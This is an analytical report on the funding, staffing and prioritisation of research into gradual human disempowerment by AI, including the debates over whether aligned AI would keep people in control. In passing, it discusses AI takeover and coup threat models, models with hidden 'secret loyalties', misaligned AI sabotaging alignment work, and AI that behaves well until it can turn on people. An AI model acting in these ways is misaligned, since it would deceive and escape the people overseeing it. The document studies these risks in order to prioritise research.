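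| Longview Philanthropy | 2 July 2026 | Typically $100,000–$2M a year for 6–18 months | Extreme power concentration |
| Cooperative AI Foundation and partners | 8 August 2026 | Up to $300,000, or $300,000–$1M, for 1–2 years | Safety of many interacting agents |
| Coefficient Giving, as announced by Arizona State University | 21 August 2026 | $10M–$30M in total | Health and wellbeing as AI advances, especially in poorer countries |
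| Foresight Institute | 31 October 2026 | Typically $30,000–$100,000, but less for Human Empowerment | When people should keep control |
| EA Funds | Always open | Typically below $150,000 | Technical safety and governance, including "post-AGI governance" |

ARIA's part in the joint call is one of the few times a public grant programme has funded this area. Another was in October 2024, when the UK AI Security Institute opened a £4 million round for research on "systemic" AI safety, with up to £200,000 per project. The institute was mainly interested in nearer-term problems, such as deepfakes and AI failures in finance or healthcare. Governments also support the field indirectly through public universities in Prague, Toronto and Montreal, which employ three of the paper's authors.

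### What the calls encourage people to study

The Future of Life Institute, Longview, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Foresight issued the funding calls closest to the gradual disempowerment thesis, but none of these calls mentions gradual disempowerment by name. Researchers who want to study it have to present their work as something else, and this affects which parts of the thesis they can study.

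Longview's call has the widest range, with twelve priority areas. Three build up the field through foundational research, monitoring what governments and AI companies do (much of which may be secret), and training or events for newcomers. Three concern AI systems and the companies that make them: detecting "secret loyalties", where someone has trained a model to serve one person or small group without its users noticing; company policies against power concentration; and AI that follows the law even when its operator would rather it didn't. Three concern state power: oversight of AI in government, safeguards against misuse of autonomous weapons, and protection from mass surveillance. The remaining areas are political economy, AI tools that help citizens understand and judge public affairs, and building computing capacity in democracies so that no single country holds most of it.

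Longview shares much of its reasoning with Kulveit and colleagues, including the worry that a state funded by AI revenue may lose interest in its citizens. A researcher could therefore get a grant to model how public revenue changes as firms automate. But Longview defines the danger as a small group gaining durable control over everyone else, and it wants proposals to focus tightly on that. In the Hammer Co. example, this definition fits the ending in which a handful of AI suppliers run the country much better than the ending in which nobody does.

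Some projects help against both one group seizing power and people gradually losing influence. Examples include preserving officials' ability to refuse orders and legislators' ability to understand what a department's AI agents are doing. Other projects help against only one of these outcomes. Spreading computing capacity across several democracies would prevent one government from dominating the rest, but people there could still lose their influence as their work became unnecessary. Similarly, a test for secret loyalties would not detect a problem in a model that faithfully serves a company under heavy competitive pressure.

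The Future of Life Institute's call for proposals was broader. It covered tyranny and monopoly, but also a scenario with no human in charge, and its suggested topics included how people keep their agency "in a world of unvalued labour". It excluded projects that would transfer power to AI systems instead of people. The institute made 13 awards, and several recipients are investigating who holds power now. CalMatters and The Markup, two American news organisations that work together, are tracking AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions. Another team is building an index of how AI contributes to authoritarian rule in different political systems. The award closest to gradual disempowerment went to Formation Research, for a model to forecast "lock-in", in which power structures become fixed for long periods.

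The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners have called for research on agents that different owners deploy on shared infrastructure. The call suits researchers who want to test Critch's idea of an automated economy that drifts in a direction nobody chose. Applicants must show why the market won't solve the problem they propose to study, which is a reasonable way to avoid paying for work that companies would do anyway. However, the call is about controlling agents, so researchers studying what happens to the people around them would need other funding. The call also excludes research designed to argue for a particular policy or law.

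Foresight's Human Empowerment strand comes closest to addressing how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence. Foresight proposes keeping human control in three situations: where it demonstrably improves results, where people have a right to it even if performance suffers, and where giving it up would be irreversible. The strand would fund a map of the tasks in which human oversight helps, or ways to detect hollow oversight, where people approve decisions they cannot judge. Its grants are among the smallest in the table, which may be enough for a pilot study but hardly for following the same institutions over many years. Foresight also strongly prefers applicants who will spend time in person at its sites.

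Structural research could fit under "strategic analysis and threat modeling", one of six subject areas in Coefficient's governance call, but the call's examples of catastrophe were deliberate misuse and loss of control over autonomous systems. An earlier version, Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals*, listed "permanent disempowerment or extinction of humanity by misaligned AI" first among extreme risks. That wording leaves out disempowerment by AI systems that do what their operators want.

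Culture gets the least attention. Longview would fund AI tools that improve political discussion, and the Future of Life Institute paid for simulations of AI manipulation on social media. None of the four closest funding calls covers what happens to culture more widely once AI systems produce most of it. For now, research on this depends on workshops and on researchers who can fit it into other projects.

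### Dependence on a few donors and on AI companies

The calls have different names and subjects, but much of the money comes from the same few sources. In the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*'s estimates of what each large funder of AI safety will give in 2026, Coefficient, Longview and the OpenAI Foundation account for about nine-tenths of the total. Many of the figures are guesses, some money is counted twice, and the estimates cover all of AI safety, of which structural risk is a small part. Even if the estimates are far off, two or three organisations changing their minds could matter more to this field than anything its researchers publish.

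Some of the newer funds share donors with the older ones. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient's money. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, an early supporter of ACS. Tallinn and Moskovitz have both put money into a new fund, Lightcone Commons. A researcher turned down by one fund may therefore have fewer independent alternatives than the number of funds suggests.

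When Coefficient closed the governance call, it said its staff would spend more time identifying gaps themselves. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes faster decisions and much larger grants, including $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. The Resolution grant is 40 times the maximum the Future of Life Institute offered for its whole programme on power concentration. Structural research gets a smaller share of this expansion, for example through a $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress and is adding programmes on the economics of AI.

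Large grants require organisations that can spend them, and this field has few. EA Funds aims to help by making small grants quickly to people starting new projects, since a first $25,000 can decide whether a pilot study happens. It argues that taking applications from anyone also turns up projects no funder would have thought to request. But it started with only about $1 million for all its subjects. Funders can also withdraw offers at short notice. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning closed in February 2026, and by the end of that month Coefficient had decided to wind down the fund behind it and support fewer projects than it had announced.

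AI companies are becoming a more important source of money. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, but the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecasts that it will give about $250 million in 2026. Its safety programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on young people, and economic impact is a separate interest. EA Funds cites an estimate that AI wealth could add between $37 billion and $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give. If so, research on how automation weakens people's influence will increasingly depend on wealth that grows as automation spreads.

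This doesn't mean that the companies decide what researchers find. *Who's in Charge?* reported that conversations with the potential to disempower users appeared to be growing more common, a finding that reflects badly on Anthropic. Access is a more immediate problem, because researchers elsewhere cannot repeat that analysis on the same conversations unless Anthropic lets them. They can study conversations that users have donated or made public, but these may not reflect typical use.

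## How neglected is the problem?

There seems to be no published count of the people who work on gradual disempowerment. The 80,000 Hours profile of the problem, which is labelled "exploratory", gives neither a headcount nor a funding figure. It names four organisations where someone might do relevant research, one of which, Coefficient Giving, is mainly a funder. Better estimates exist for AI safety as a whole and for work on extreme power concentration. Any estimate for gradual disempowerment has to be worked out from those, and it depends heavily on who is counted as working on the problem.

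### Researchers

The most recent census of AI safety is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, from September 2025. McAleese (2025) listed the organisations he could find and estimated the full-time-equivalent staff of each. He estimated that about 600 people worked in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. He put recent growth at roughly 21% a year for technical staff and 30% for non-technical staff. If both rates held, the total would now be close to 1,400.

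These numbers are rough. McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made what he calls an intuitive guess. He estimated that Google DeepMind had 30 technical safety staff, but a reader thought the team had more than 40. Another reader noticed that his new figures for past years were consistently higher than his old ones. If he tends to discover people several years late, the true total could be 50% to 100% higher than his count. McAleese replied that he had also listed more organisations this time and used a simpler model for the early years.

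His tables give some idea of how small the structural part is. They list five people at ACS, eight at Forethought and two at Formation Research, which studies lock-in. These 15 people are a little over 1% of the field. Adding the AI Objectives Institute and two groups that work on aligning many agents at once brings the total to 42, or just under 4%. Both figures include people who spend most of their time on something else, but the tables also omit David Duvenaud's group in Toronto and list David Krueger's former group in Cambridge under reinforcement learning.

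Estimates for power concentration are similar. In September 2025, Hadshar knew of "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations" working on it, and fewer who did so full time. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* contrasts "only tens" of people on power concentration with about 1,000 on AI alignment and control. This comparison is somewhat unfair because the 1,000 comes from McAleese's total, and nearly half of the people in it work on policy or advocacy, including Forethought's eight, who study power concentration. If we count only his 600 technical researchers and take "tens" to mean 30, the ratio would be twenty to one, which is still large.

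Other counts of the whole field differ much more, mostly because they measure different things. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, an earlier 80,000 Hours profile, counted only people working directly on AI safety, and its author explained in a discussion of the profile that this excluded himself and anyone still training for such work. Elsewhere, 80,000 Hours says fewer than 10,000 people worldwide work on reducing the risks from AI. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, looked at how AI companies are staffed and suggested that the people focused on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred.

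### Money and publications

Spending comparisons make the problem look even more neglected. 80,000 Hours puts annual spending on AI alignment and control at about $1 billion, compared with $10 billion for catastrophic pandemics and $100 billion for climate change. These are order-of-magnitude figures, and the one for AI is an upper estimate. For AI-enabled power concentration, Hadshar knew of one public grant programme, worth $4 million, although more money was available privately.

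That is 0.4% of the alignment figure, but the comparison sets a single programme against a yearly total, and it is out of date. Two grants at the top of the range that Longview Philanthropy described as typical in 2026 would equal the $4 million within a year. Funding figures also leave out a good deal of effort. For example, a political scientist on a university salary can spend years studying how states treat citizens they don't need, and her salary won't be counted in any total for AI risk.

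Publication counts are harder to interpret because structural risk has no category of its own. From 2019 to mid-2026, the three leading machine-learning conferences accepted about 2,300 papers on AI safety, or 4% of their total, based on a language model's classification of titles and abstracts. More than 650 of these are about interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Only 45 are about the safety of many interacting agents, 26 about policy and governance, and 8 about strategy and forecasting. If all the papers on structural risk fell into those last three categories, they would make up at most 3.4% of the safety papers.

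This is a reasonable measure of how much structural research reaches machine-learning researchers, but a poor measure of how much exists, because it leaves out all economics and political science journals, as well as the workshop papers, reports and forum posts where much of the agenda first appeared. Google Scholar covers more fields, and researchers there choose labels for their own interests. McAleese found 45 people with the AI governance label in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025.

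### Where to draw the boundary

Labour economists who study which jobs AI will replace are working on the first step of the gradual disempowerment argument, even if they have never heard of it. Whether to count them as working on the problem matters because researchers usually use headcounts to judge which problems to prioritise.

Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, argued that the benefits of work on an area with many separate problems tend to grow with the logarithm of the resources invested. People solve the cheapest problems first, so each further success costs more. For example, American regulators approved new drugs at a roughly steady rate for decades while spending on research grew exponentially. If R is the number of people in a field and B is the benefit of their work, then

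B = k ln R + c,

where k and c are constants. The value of one more person is the slope of this curve, k/R.

This means that every doubling of the field brings the same benefit. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world’s problems* uses the same idea to define solvability as the percentage of a problem that doubling the resources would be expected to solve. Suppose a doubling would solve 1% of the problem of gradual disempowerment. Solving that 1% takes 50 newcomers if only 50 specialists count as the field, but 5,000 if 5,000 labour economists, political scientists and ethicists count. Each newcomer is worth a hundred times as much in the first case, although only the definition of the field has changed.

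The table uses illustrative numbers to show the effect of the boundary. The value of one more researcher is set at 100 when only the 50 specialists are counted.

| Who counts | People | One more researcher, logarithmic returns | One more researcher, square-root returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists only | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Specialists, plus 5,000 social scientists at 2% each | 150 | 33 | 58 |
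| Social scientists counted in full | 5,000 | 1 | 10 |

The middle row gives partial weight to partly relevant work. 80,000 Hours does this for pandemics. The world spends around $130 billion a year on preventing and limiting outbreaks, but most of it would not help against a new engineered disease. The biosecurity expert Greg Lewis weighted the spending by its relevance to the worst cases and got $1–10 billion. Doing the same for structural risk would require judging how relevant a paper on wages is to whether people will keep their influence. The 2% in the table is a guess. At 20%, the total would be 1,050 people, and the value of adding one more would drop to about 5.

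The last column matters because the logarithmic rule may not hold for such a young field. Cotton-Barratt warns that the rule breaks down at the very beginning, and cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler. It found that the number of leading contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root in new ones. If B = k√R, the value of one more person is k/(2√R), so counting 5,000 people instead of 50 reduces that value tenfold rather than a hundredfold. The tenfold reduction is probably closer for gradual disempowerment, although the number of leading contributors is an uncertain guide to how much a field has achieved.

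In a comment on Hadshar's forum post about power concentration, a Coefficient Giving staff member expected it to be "rough going for the first 50 people", who would have to clarify the problem before others could work on it. The commenter hoped that ten times as many people would be working on it by 2027. If returns are logarithmic, that growth would cut the value of adding one more person to a tenth of what it was. Estimates of neglectedness therefore go out of date quickly, especially when they persuade people to join. In June 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* suggested that, because so few people worked on AI-enabled power grabs, it might be even more important to consider working on them than on AI takeover. It added that the problem might turn out to be less pressing as more people looked into it.

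*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* raises a more basic objection to using neglectedness at all, which is that other funders may have stayed away because they know something about a problem's importance or tractability. In that case, a low headcount is partly evidence that the problem is less important or less tractable than it looks. The essay suggests looking for causes that people neglect for reasons unrelated to how much good work on them could do.

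Structural risk may be neglected for innocent reasons. Justin, a newcomer to AI governance writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that misalignment and misuse get most of the attention partly because they are the first dangers anyone would think of. He compared them to the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons's fear that Britain would run out of coal, which kept Jevons from asking what would happen if people went on burning it. The work also falls between machine learning and social science, so neither group sees it as its job. But Hadshar, who has looked closely at power concentration, still advises most readers to bear it in mind rather than work on it directly for now, because efforts to prevent it could backfire and she is not yet confident that any approach could make good use of large numbers of people.

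### How large the risk looks to experts

A few dozen people might be enough if the danger were small. The broadest recent evidence on its size comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which Alexander Saeri and colleagues published in June 2026. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

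The experts considered 24 risks over the next five years. For each risk they said they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for "business as usual", with no new measures against AI risks, and once for a scenario where companies and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

The experts who rated power centralisation gave it, on average, an 18.0% chance of causing catastrophic harm under business as usual (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%) and about 11% with pragmatic efforts. The estimate for competition between developers, another structural risk, fell further, from 16.6% to 7%. When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, 23.5% included power centralisation, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

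Of the 24 risks, loss of human agency is the closest to gradual disempowerment. It was not among the five most severe risks under business as usual or the five most common concerns. The panel gave all 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 even if companies and governments make pragmatic efforts. Only five risks exceeded 10%, and loss of human agency was not one of them, so its estimated chance is between 5% and 10%.

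These figures count an event as a catastrophe if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to something intangible, such as democracy, so they don't measure the chance that people lose control of their societies. 80,000 Hours puts the economic damage from COVID-19 at over $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold is lenient. Forecasting tournaments that asked about much larger disasters, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

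The panel may also be biased towards concern. Some experts nominated themselves, and every expert rated only risks in their own areas, which they may be unusually worried about. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. Their answers are personal degrees of belief with no track record of accuracy, and they probably imagined different policies when they read "pragmatic".

Other features of the study, however, could lead it to understate the long-term risk of gradual disempowerment. A process that takes decades would cause little of its harm by 2030, and Saeri and colleagues note that experts may find it easier to picture a security disaster reaching the threshold than a slow social change. The low ranking of human agency is therefore weak evidence that the long-term risk is small.

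The Delphi study's risk estimates can't be compared directly with the headcounts, because the panel's definition of power centralisation includes unfair distribution of AI's benefits and growing inequality. AI misalignment scored about 17% under business as usual, almost the same as power centralisation, and it has at least 600 technical researchers, while power concentration has a few dozen. But a headcount that matched the panel's definition would also include everyone who works on competition law or inequality in the AI industry, so the gap would be smaller. The study doesn't give a separate estimate for the narrower risk that those few dozen people work on.

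### Crowded and empty parts

Some parts of the subject are much more neglected than others. Longview Philanthropy says that most of the twelve areas in its call, which include surveillance, autonomous weapons and political economy, already have active research communities. It wanted those communities to consider AI much more capable than today's. Hadshar likewise counts much of what governments, courts, academics and civil society do as work against milder concentrations of power. A new estimate of which jobs AI could automate, or a new proposal for transparency in government, adds to an area where many people already work, even if it cites Kulveit and colleagues on gradual disempowerment.

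Much less research connects these subjects, for example by comparing the different routes to extreme power concentration. Hadshar also found surprisingly little on how people might lose the ability to understand what is happening and organise against it. Many researchers study false information, and 22.1% of the Delphi panel named disinformation and influence as a top concern, but Hadshar was asking about a later point, after which a society can no longer notice or correct its other failures.

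By the same standard, two more parts of the thesis look almost entirely neglected. One is how strongly losses in the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another. The other is culture itself, where the main funding calls offer little. For a researcher who could work on either, the first row of the table is probably a better guide than the last. She may have trouble finding a post, though. Hadshar warns that there are not many jobs even in power concentration, which has more funding.

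## Why do many technical alignment researchers give it low priority?

Few technical alignment researchers have moved into work on gradual disempowerment, although they already accept that AI could cause a catastrophe. Some believe the danger is unlikely or can wait, and events could show whether they are right. Others have practical reasons to stay in their current work, such as their training or their employer, and these may be good reasons for an individual even if the gradual disempowerment thesis is correct.

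Surveys give only a rough idea of how common these views are. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020 which routes to an existential catastrophe they found most likely, and 75 replied. Two earlier surveys had asked how likely a catastrophe was. According to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a 2021 commentary, one of them found that people in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the chance at about 20%, while ordinary technical researchers put it at about 7%.

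The 2020 survey took place more than four years before anyone used the term "gradual disempowerment". Its scenarios also overlapped, and in a discussion of the survey one of its authors advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". One question covered both using AI too much and using it too little, so people with opposite fears would have given the same answer. In the Delphi study of late 2025, the panel ranked loss of human agency fairly low, but it extended well beyond alignment researchers and looked only five years ahead. The reasons below come mostly from essays and online debates, which show what the arguments are but not how many people accept them.

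### Aligned AI would act for its owners

Paul Christiano gave the most developed reason for thinking that alignment could be enough. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), he imagined that AI systems with goals of their own control 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. The assumption is that for every strategy the AI systems might use to gain influence, a group of people with similar resources has an equivalent strategy that works equally well. For example, if the AI systems grow rich by building factories, people can tell their own, aligned AI to build factories and pay them the profits. If the assumption holds, people can expect to keep about 99% of the influence over the long-run future.

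The calculation comes from another researcher, Jessica Taylor, who divides the people into 99 groups with 1% of the resources each. If every group can copy whatever the AI systems do, the 99 groups and the AI systems are all in the same position, so each can expect 1/100 of the influence and the people together can expect 99/100. People only need to own resources and have AI that acts for them, so they can expect this share without working or understanding the strategies. Christiano thought they should collect "flexible" influence, such as money, which they can hold now and decide how to use later.

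Christiano listed eleven ways this assumption could fail and concluded that it isn't strictly true but is a good enough approximation to reason with. He considered failed alignment the most important. Several others matter for gradual disempowerment, because they could leave people slower, poorer or easier to persuade than their competitors.

People would be slower if they insisted on supervising their AI. In the online debate about *Gradual Disempowerment*, a supporter of the thesis imagined two companies whose AI systems obey them. One asks its AI for as much power as possible, and the other asks for the same on condition that its people stay in charge. The supporter expected the first company to win and its people to lose control. A critic replied that the condition puts the second company at almost no disadvantage, because its AI can act just as fast as its rival's and only has to defer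 to people about how the winnings are eventually used. It must also keep people alive, but feeding all of humanity costs about 1% of world output. Another participant called this a low standard, since keeping everyone as comfortable as they are now would take roughly all of today's output, although that would be a smaller share of a larger economy.

The critic then considered what happens if alignment is unfinished and the second company must delay to make its AI trustworthy. Suppose its lead is equally likely to be anything from minus three to plus three months, and one extra month of safety work has a 50% chance of success. It stays ahead in two cases out of six, so its chance of winning with AI it controls is

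1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6,

compared with 1/2 if it needed no delay. This is a heavy cost, but the critic expected the company to pay it only once. The supporter expected safety to go on costing something, because checking each new system would remain expensive and careless rivals would skip the checks. Over time the difference is large. With made-up figures, a company that loses 10% of its relative position once keeps 90%, while one that grows 1% more slowly than its rivals every month has only 30% left after ten years.

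Being poorer is a more basic difficulty. The calculation shows that people keep the share they start with, which does little for former Hammer Co. staff who owned no stock. Christiano observed that a minority cannot always copy a majority's strategy, though a majority can copy a minority's. People also spend most of their money on living expenses. If the AI systems put all of their 1% into gaining influence and people put in only a tenth of their 99%, the AI share of the total becomes 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9%. Christiano thought a majority might win back such losses, for example by taxing savers.

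Caring about avoiding disaster can also be a handicap. A game from the debate over Christiano's post has two players, A and B. A scores 3 for winning, 2 if B wins and 0 if there is a disaster. B scores 3 for winning and 0 otherwise. A moves first and can surrender, gamble on a 60% chance of victory and a 40% chance of disaster, or pass. If A passes, B has the same options, and if both pass, each has an even chance of winning. B would gamble, for an expected score of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, rather than pass, for 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A can therefore expect 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from passing and 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from gambling, so A surrenders and gets 2, even though both players have the same moves. Taylor's calculation doesn't apply here because it assumes that one side's loss is the other's gain, and a disaster hurts both.

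Persuasion could defeat even a perfectly obedient AI, because a rival can win by changing what the AI's owner wants. People could protect themselves by avoiding conversations that might manipulate them, but Christiano doubted they would accept so much isolation. He also suggested that simple ideologies may be easier to spread than complicated values, and that this matters even before AI becomes very powerful. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about culture, so the strategy-stealing argument is weakest against the cultural part of their thesis, which researchers study least.

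### Would leaders act on a warning?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes written after a couple of days with the paper, Tom Davidson of Forethought argues that leaders with aligned AI would not drift into losing control. A few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies. If alignment works, each can ask a truthful AI where current policies lead, and each has a selfish reason to stay in power. They also deal with one another repeatedly, so anyone who breaks an agreement can expect the others to retaliate. Davidson guesses that everyone losing control despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

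Ryan Greenblatt, who works on technical AI safety, takes a similar view. In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), he wrote that aligned AI representatives would mostly resolve the problem by helping people use the power they have now. The "intelligence curse" is the idea that states and companies will neglect people whose work they no longer need. Greenblatt doubted that these dangers would disempower everybody, but he thought power might well become concentrated in a smaller group. He spent about an hour and a half on the post, so it is better evidence of his priorities than of how hard the problem is.

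Supporters of the thesis reply that good advice doesn't solve a problem that nobody can solve alone. In a discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* wrote that even fully aligned personal representatives won't necessarily overcome such problems in people's favour. Supporters usually compare this to climate change, where governments have had detailed scientific warnings and still do less than the warnings call for. Representatives may also be unequal. One commenter imagined a citizen with a single weak model facing a government that runs tens of thousands of much stronger ones, and expected the citizen's model to end up agreeing with whatever the government wanted.

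Davidson tried to write the best case against his own view. In his version, two countries want their AI systems to enforce an agreement, but each system would first have to inspect the other's code and training data. Neither country will admit a foreign system that its own AI hasn't checked, so the inspections never begin. Meanwhile, AI companies stop offering models that tell the truth about topics that embarrass the companies. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still thought a catastrophe of this kind unlikely. He reasoned that customers would demand truthful answers wherever they could check them, which might make models truthful elsewhere, and that companies could keep truthful models for internal use.

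The argument from aligned advisers is strongest for presidents and chief executives, who have the power to act on a warning, and much weaker for ordinary people. Davidson accepts this, but he calls ordinary people's loss of influence "power concentration", so part of his disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues is about whose loss of influence counts as gradual disempowerment.

Researchers also disagree about what "aligned" means. Kulveit wrote in reply to Davidson that the gradual disempowerment thesis holds even if AI does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between the developer's wishes tolerably well. It would fail only if alignment meant something much stronger, such as carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Davidson answered that with tolerably aligned AI he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power. But as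 another participant pointed out, AI that well aligned wouldn't be much of a takeover threat either. A fair comparison has to make the same assumption about alignment for both risks. If technical researchers assume that alignment works when they assess gradual disempowerment, but that it may not when they assess takeover, part of the difference they see between the risks comes from those assumptions.

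### Owners and voters would keep control

People could lose their wages and still have an income. Davidson points out that if AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If the systems do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of the computing power they run on, leaving the systems nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50%. He suggests that the state could use such taxes to give everyone investments and let people spend only the returns, so that their income would not depend on a new political decision every year. That income would still depend on future governments leaving the law in place.

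Kulveit replied to Davidson that legal power can become empty while its forms survive. Britain's medieval tax collectors raised money for the king to use. Today's tax office still collects it in His Majesty's name, but he has very little say in the matter. A reader objected that kings did not lose their power unnoticed. Parliament's side executed Charles I and drove out James II, and later kings had good reason to give way peacefully. The closest parallel would then be a violent AI takeover in some countries followed by peaceful surrender in others, which is the kind of danger alignment researchers already study. The objection greatly weakens the British example, though it doesn't prove that leaders only ever lose power by force.

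Kulveit also thought that automation would make people depend more on the state to enforce property rights. Davidson asked why, since owners already depend on it completely. Someone answering on Kulveit's behalf said that a worker who loses her savings can earn more money, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. They also noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Another participant replied that the rules would also exclude most AI systems, so they would give rich people an advantage over everyone else but wouldn't give AI an advantage over people. Economists can test some of these claims with models that don't assume ownership is secure.

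Davidson and Kulveit have a similar disagreement about culture. Davidson expects people who have most of the money to shape culture by choosing what to buy. Kulveit thinks this ignores how far culture determines what people want. He claims, for example, that anonymous social media accounts run by people with almost no money influence what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times richer. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that produce culture, and that anyone badly harmed by their own ideas would lose influence. The second point may be true of an individual who neglects his business, but it is less reassuring if everyone's ideas change together.

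### A faster danger might come first

The case for putting alignment first is stronger if very capable AI arrives soon and suddenly, because misaligned systems or a coup could then determine who controls the future before slow changes in the economy and culture have much effect. Greenblatt says he concentrates on misalignment because he thinks it is fairly likely to disempower everyone. Kulveit accepts part of this argument in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025). He agrees that gradual disempowerment matters most if no rapid loss of control comes first, and he considers the risk of a rapid loss unacceptably high. David Duvenaud, his co-author, told Robert Wiblin that he puts the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80%. That period is long enough for either slow or sudden processes to cause it.

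Even a high chance of sudden disaster doesn't settle which problem an extra researcher should choose. Suppose there is an 80% chance that misalignment or a coup comes first, so that work on gradual disempowerment pays off in only one future out of five. Suppose also that alignment has twenty times as many researchers, which is the ratio estimated earlier for power concentration, and that doubling either field would bring the same benefit. One more person working on gradual disempowerment would then be worth

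20 × 1/5 = 4

times as much as one more in alignment, even if alignment work paid off in every future. The advantage disappears if doubling the field of gradual disempowerment would bring less than a quarter of the benefit that doubling alignment would. Short timelines might have that effect too, because new laws and long-term social research take years. Tractability is therefore at least as important to the low ranking as speed.

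The fast and slow dangers may also be connected. Kulveit argues that gradual disempowerment makes coups more likely. A leader who no longer needs soldiers or officials to obey him has fewer people to win over before seizing power. AI companies could also hand over their own work to AI quickly, leaving fewer staff who would notice a misaligned system. If the dangers are connected in these ways, some research on gradual disempowerment would also help in fast scenarios.

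### Later AI could solve the problem

Davidson argues that much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait. An AI takeover or a coup needs attention in advance because it may be too late to respond once it is obvious. Gradual disempowerment would happen in the open, people would understand it better as it unfolded, and they would have powerful AI to help. If AI systems were only slightly misaligned, people could set millions of them to work on alignment at more than 100 times human speed. Davidson expects that these systems would either be good enough to make each generation better aligned than the last or be so badly misaligned that they sabotaged the work, which is the ordinary takeover problem. He thinks the gradual disempowerment thesis mostly depends on mild misalignment lasting a long time, and he expects it would not.

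Kulveit says he often hears a shorter version from alignment researchers, that either future aligned AI will solve the problem or humanity is doomed anyway. He accepts that better thinking might solve it, but asks whose instructions the AI would follow. The most capable systems will probably come from a large company or a government, and weaker AI will already have changed that institution's incentives and reduced its need for people. For example, a government's AI might give it excellent advice on staying in power. Kulveit's answer relies on his belief that large institutions often control the people who nominally run them. Christiano thought in 2019 that institutions were considerably weaker than people in the relevant sense and would probably remain so for some time, though he would have worried about them more if AI alignment were not an issue.

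Some of the work could reasonably wait, including the theory of hierarchical agency that Douglas expected aligned AI to produce. But waiting is safe only if, when the problem becomes obvious, people still have the power to act and have AI that works for them. Measurements of today's human influence can't wait, because nobody can collect them later.

### Skills, feedback and employers

An alignment researcher may believe the gradual disempowerment thesis and still have good reasons not to work on the problem. One commenter on Kulveit's essay thought such arguments were important and did not know how to refute them, but had many ideas for technical alignment and none for gradual disempowerment. The commenter admitted being tempted to dismiss the problem for this reason, and decided to stay in alignment because the work was going well, but thought others in alignment and governance should consider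 working on gradual disempowerment. Comparative advantage can justify one person's choice without showing that the field as a whole has the right balance.

Duvenaud thinks there is still too little money for research on AI that behaves well until it can get away with turning against people, and he calls gradual disempowerment "much less shovel-ready as a discipline". He also says the two problems may need different skills, in which case they compete less for the same people. A commenter on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues thought that the disputed assumptions matter in many more scenarios than the paper describes, and that researchers might do better to work on those assumptions directly than on something more "systemic".

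Technical alignment research also tends to give faster feedback. A researcher can train a model to hide information, test a method for detecting this, and find out fairly quickly whether it works. Other groups can then try to improve on the result. Someone who proposes a law to preserve citizens' influence may wait decades to see its effect, and may never know what would have happened without it. Researchers also have no agreed benchmark for human influence, so a newcomer can't easily show that her method is better than the last one. Slow feedback and the lack of a benchmark are good reasons for a doctoral student to hesitate to work on the problem, although they don't make the danger smaller.

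Employers may also affect what researchers take seriously. Kulveit believes that AI companies have little interest in their staff engaging deeply with gradual disempowerment. The companies' founders worried about power and technical risks, and their plans assume that influence over the technology will be enough. He notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes advances in biology in detail in an essay on AI's benefits, but says only that society will need a conversation about how to organise the economy. Outside the companies, Kulveit says, careers and funding favour established ideas about AI risk, and probably fewer than ten economists took the problem seriously when he wrote in February 2025.

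Anthropic's record since then doesn't fit this account very well. The company supplied the conversations for *Who's in Charge?* and employed Duvenaud for a time. It may be more willing to support measurements of individual conversations than research into whether its business weakens people's influence over society, but one company's choices are weak evidence either way.

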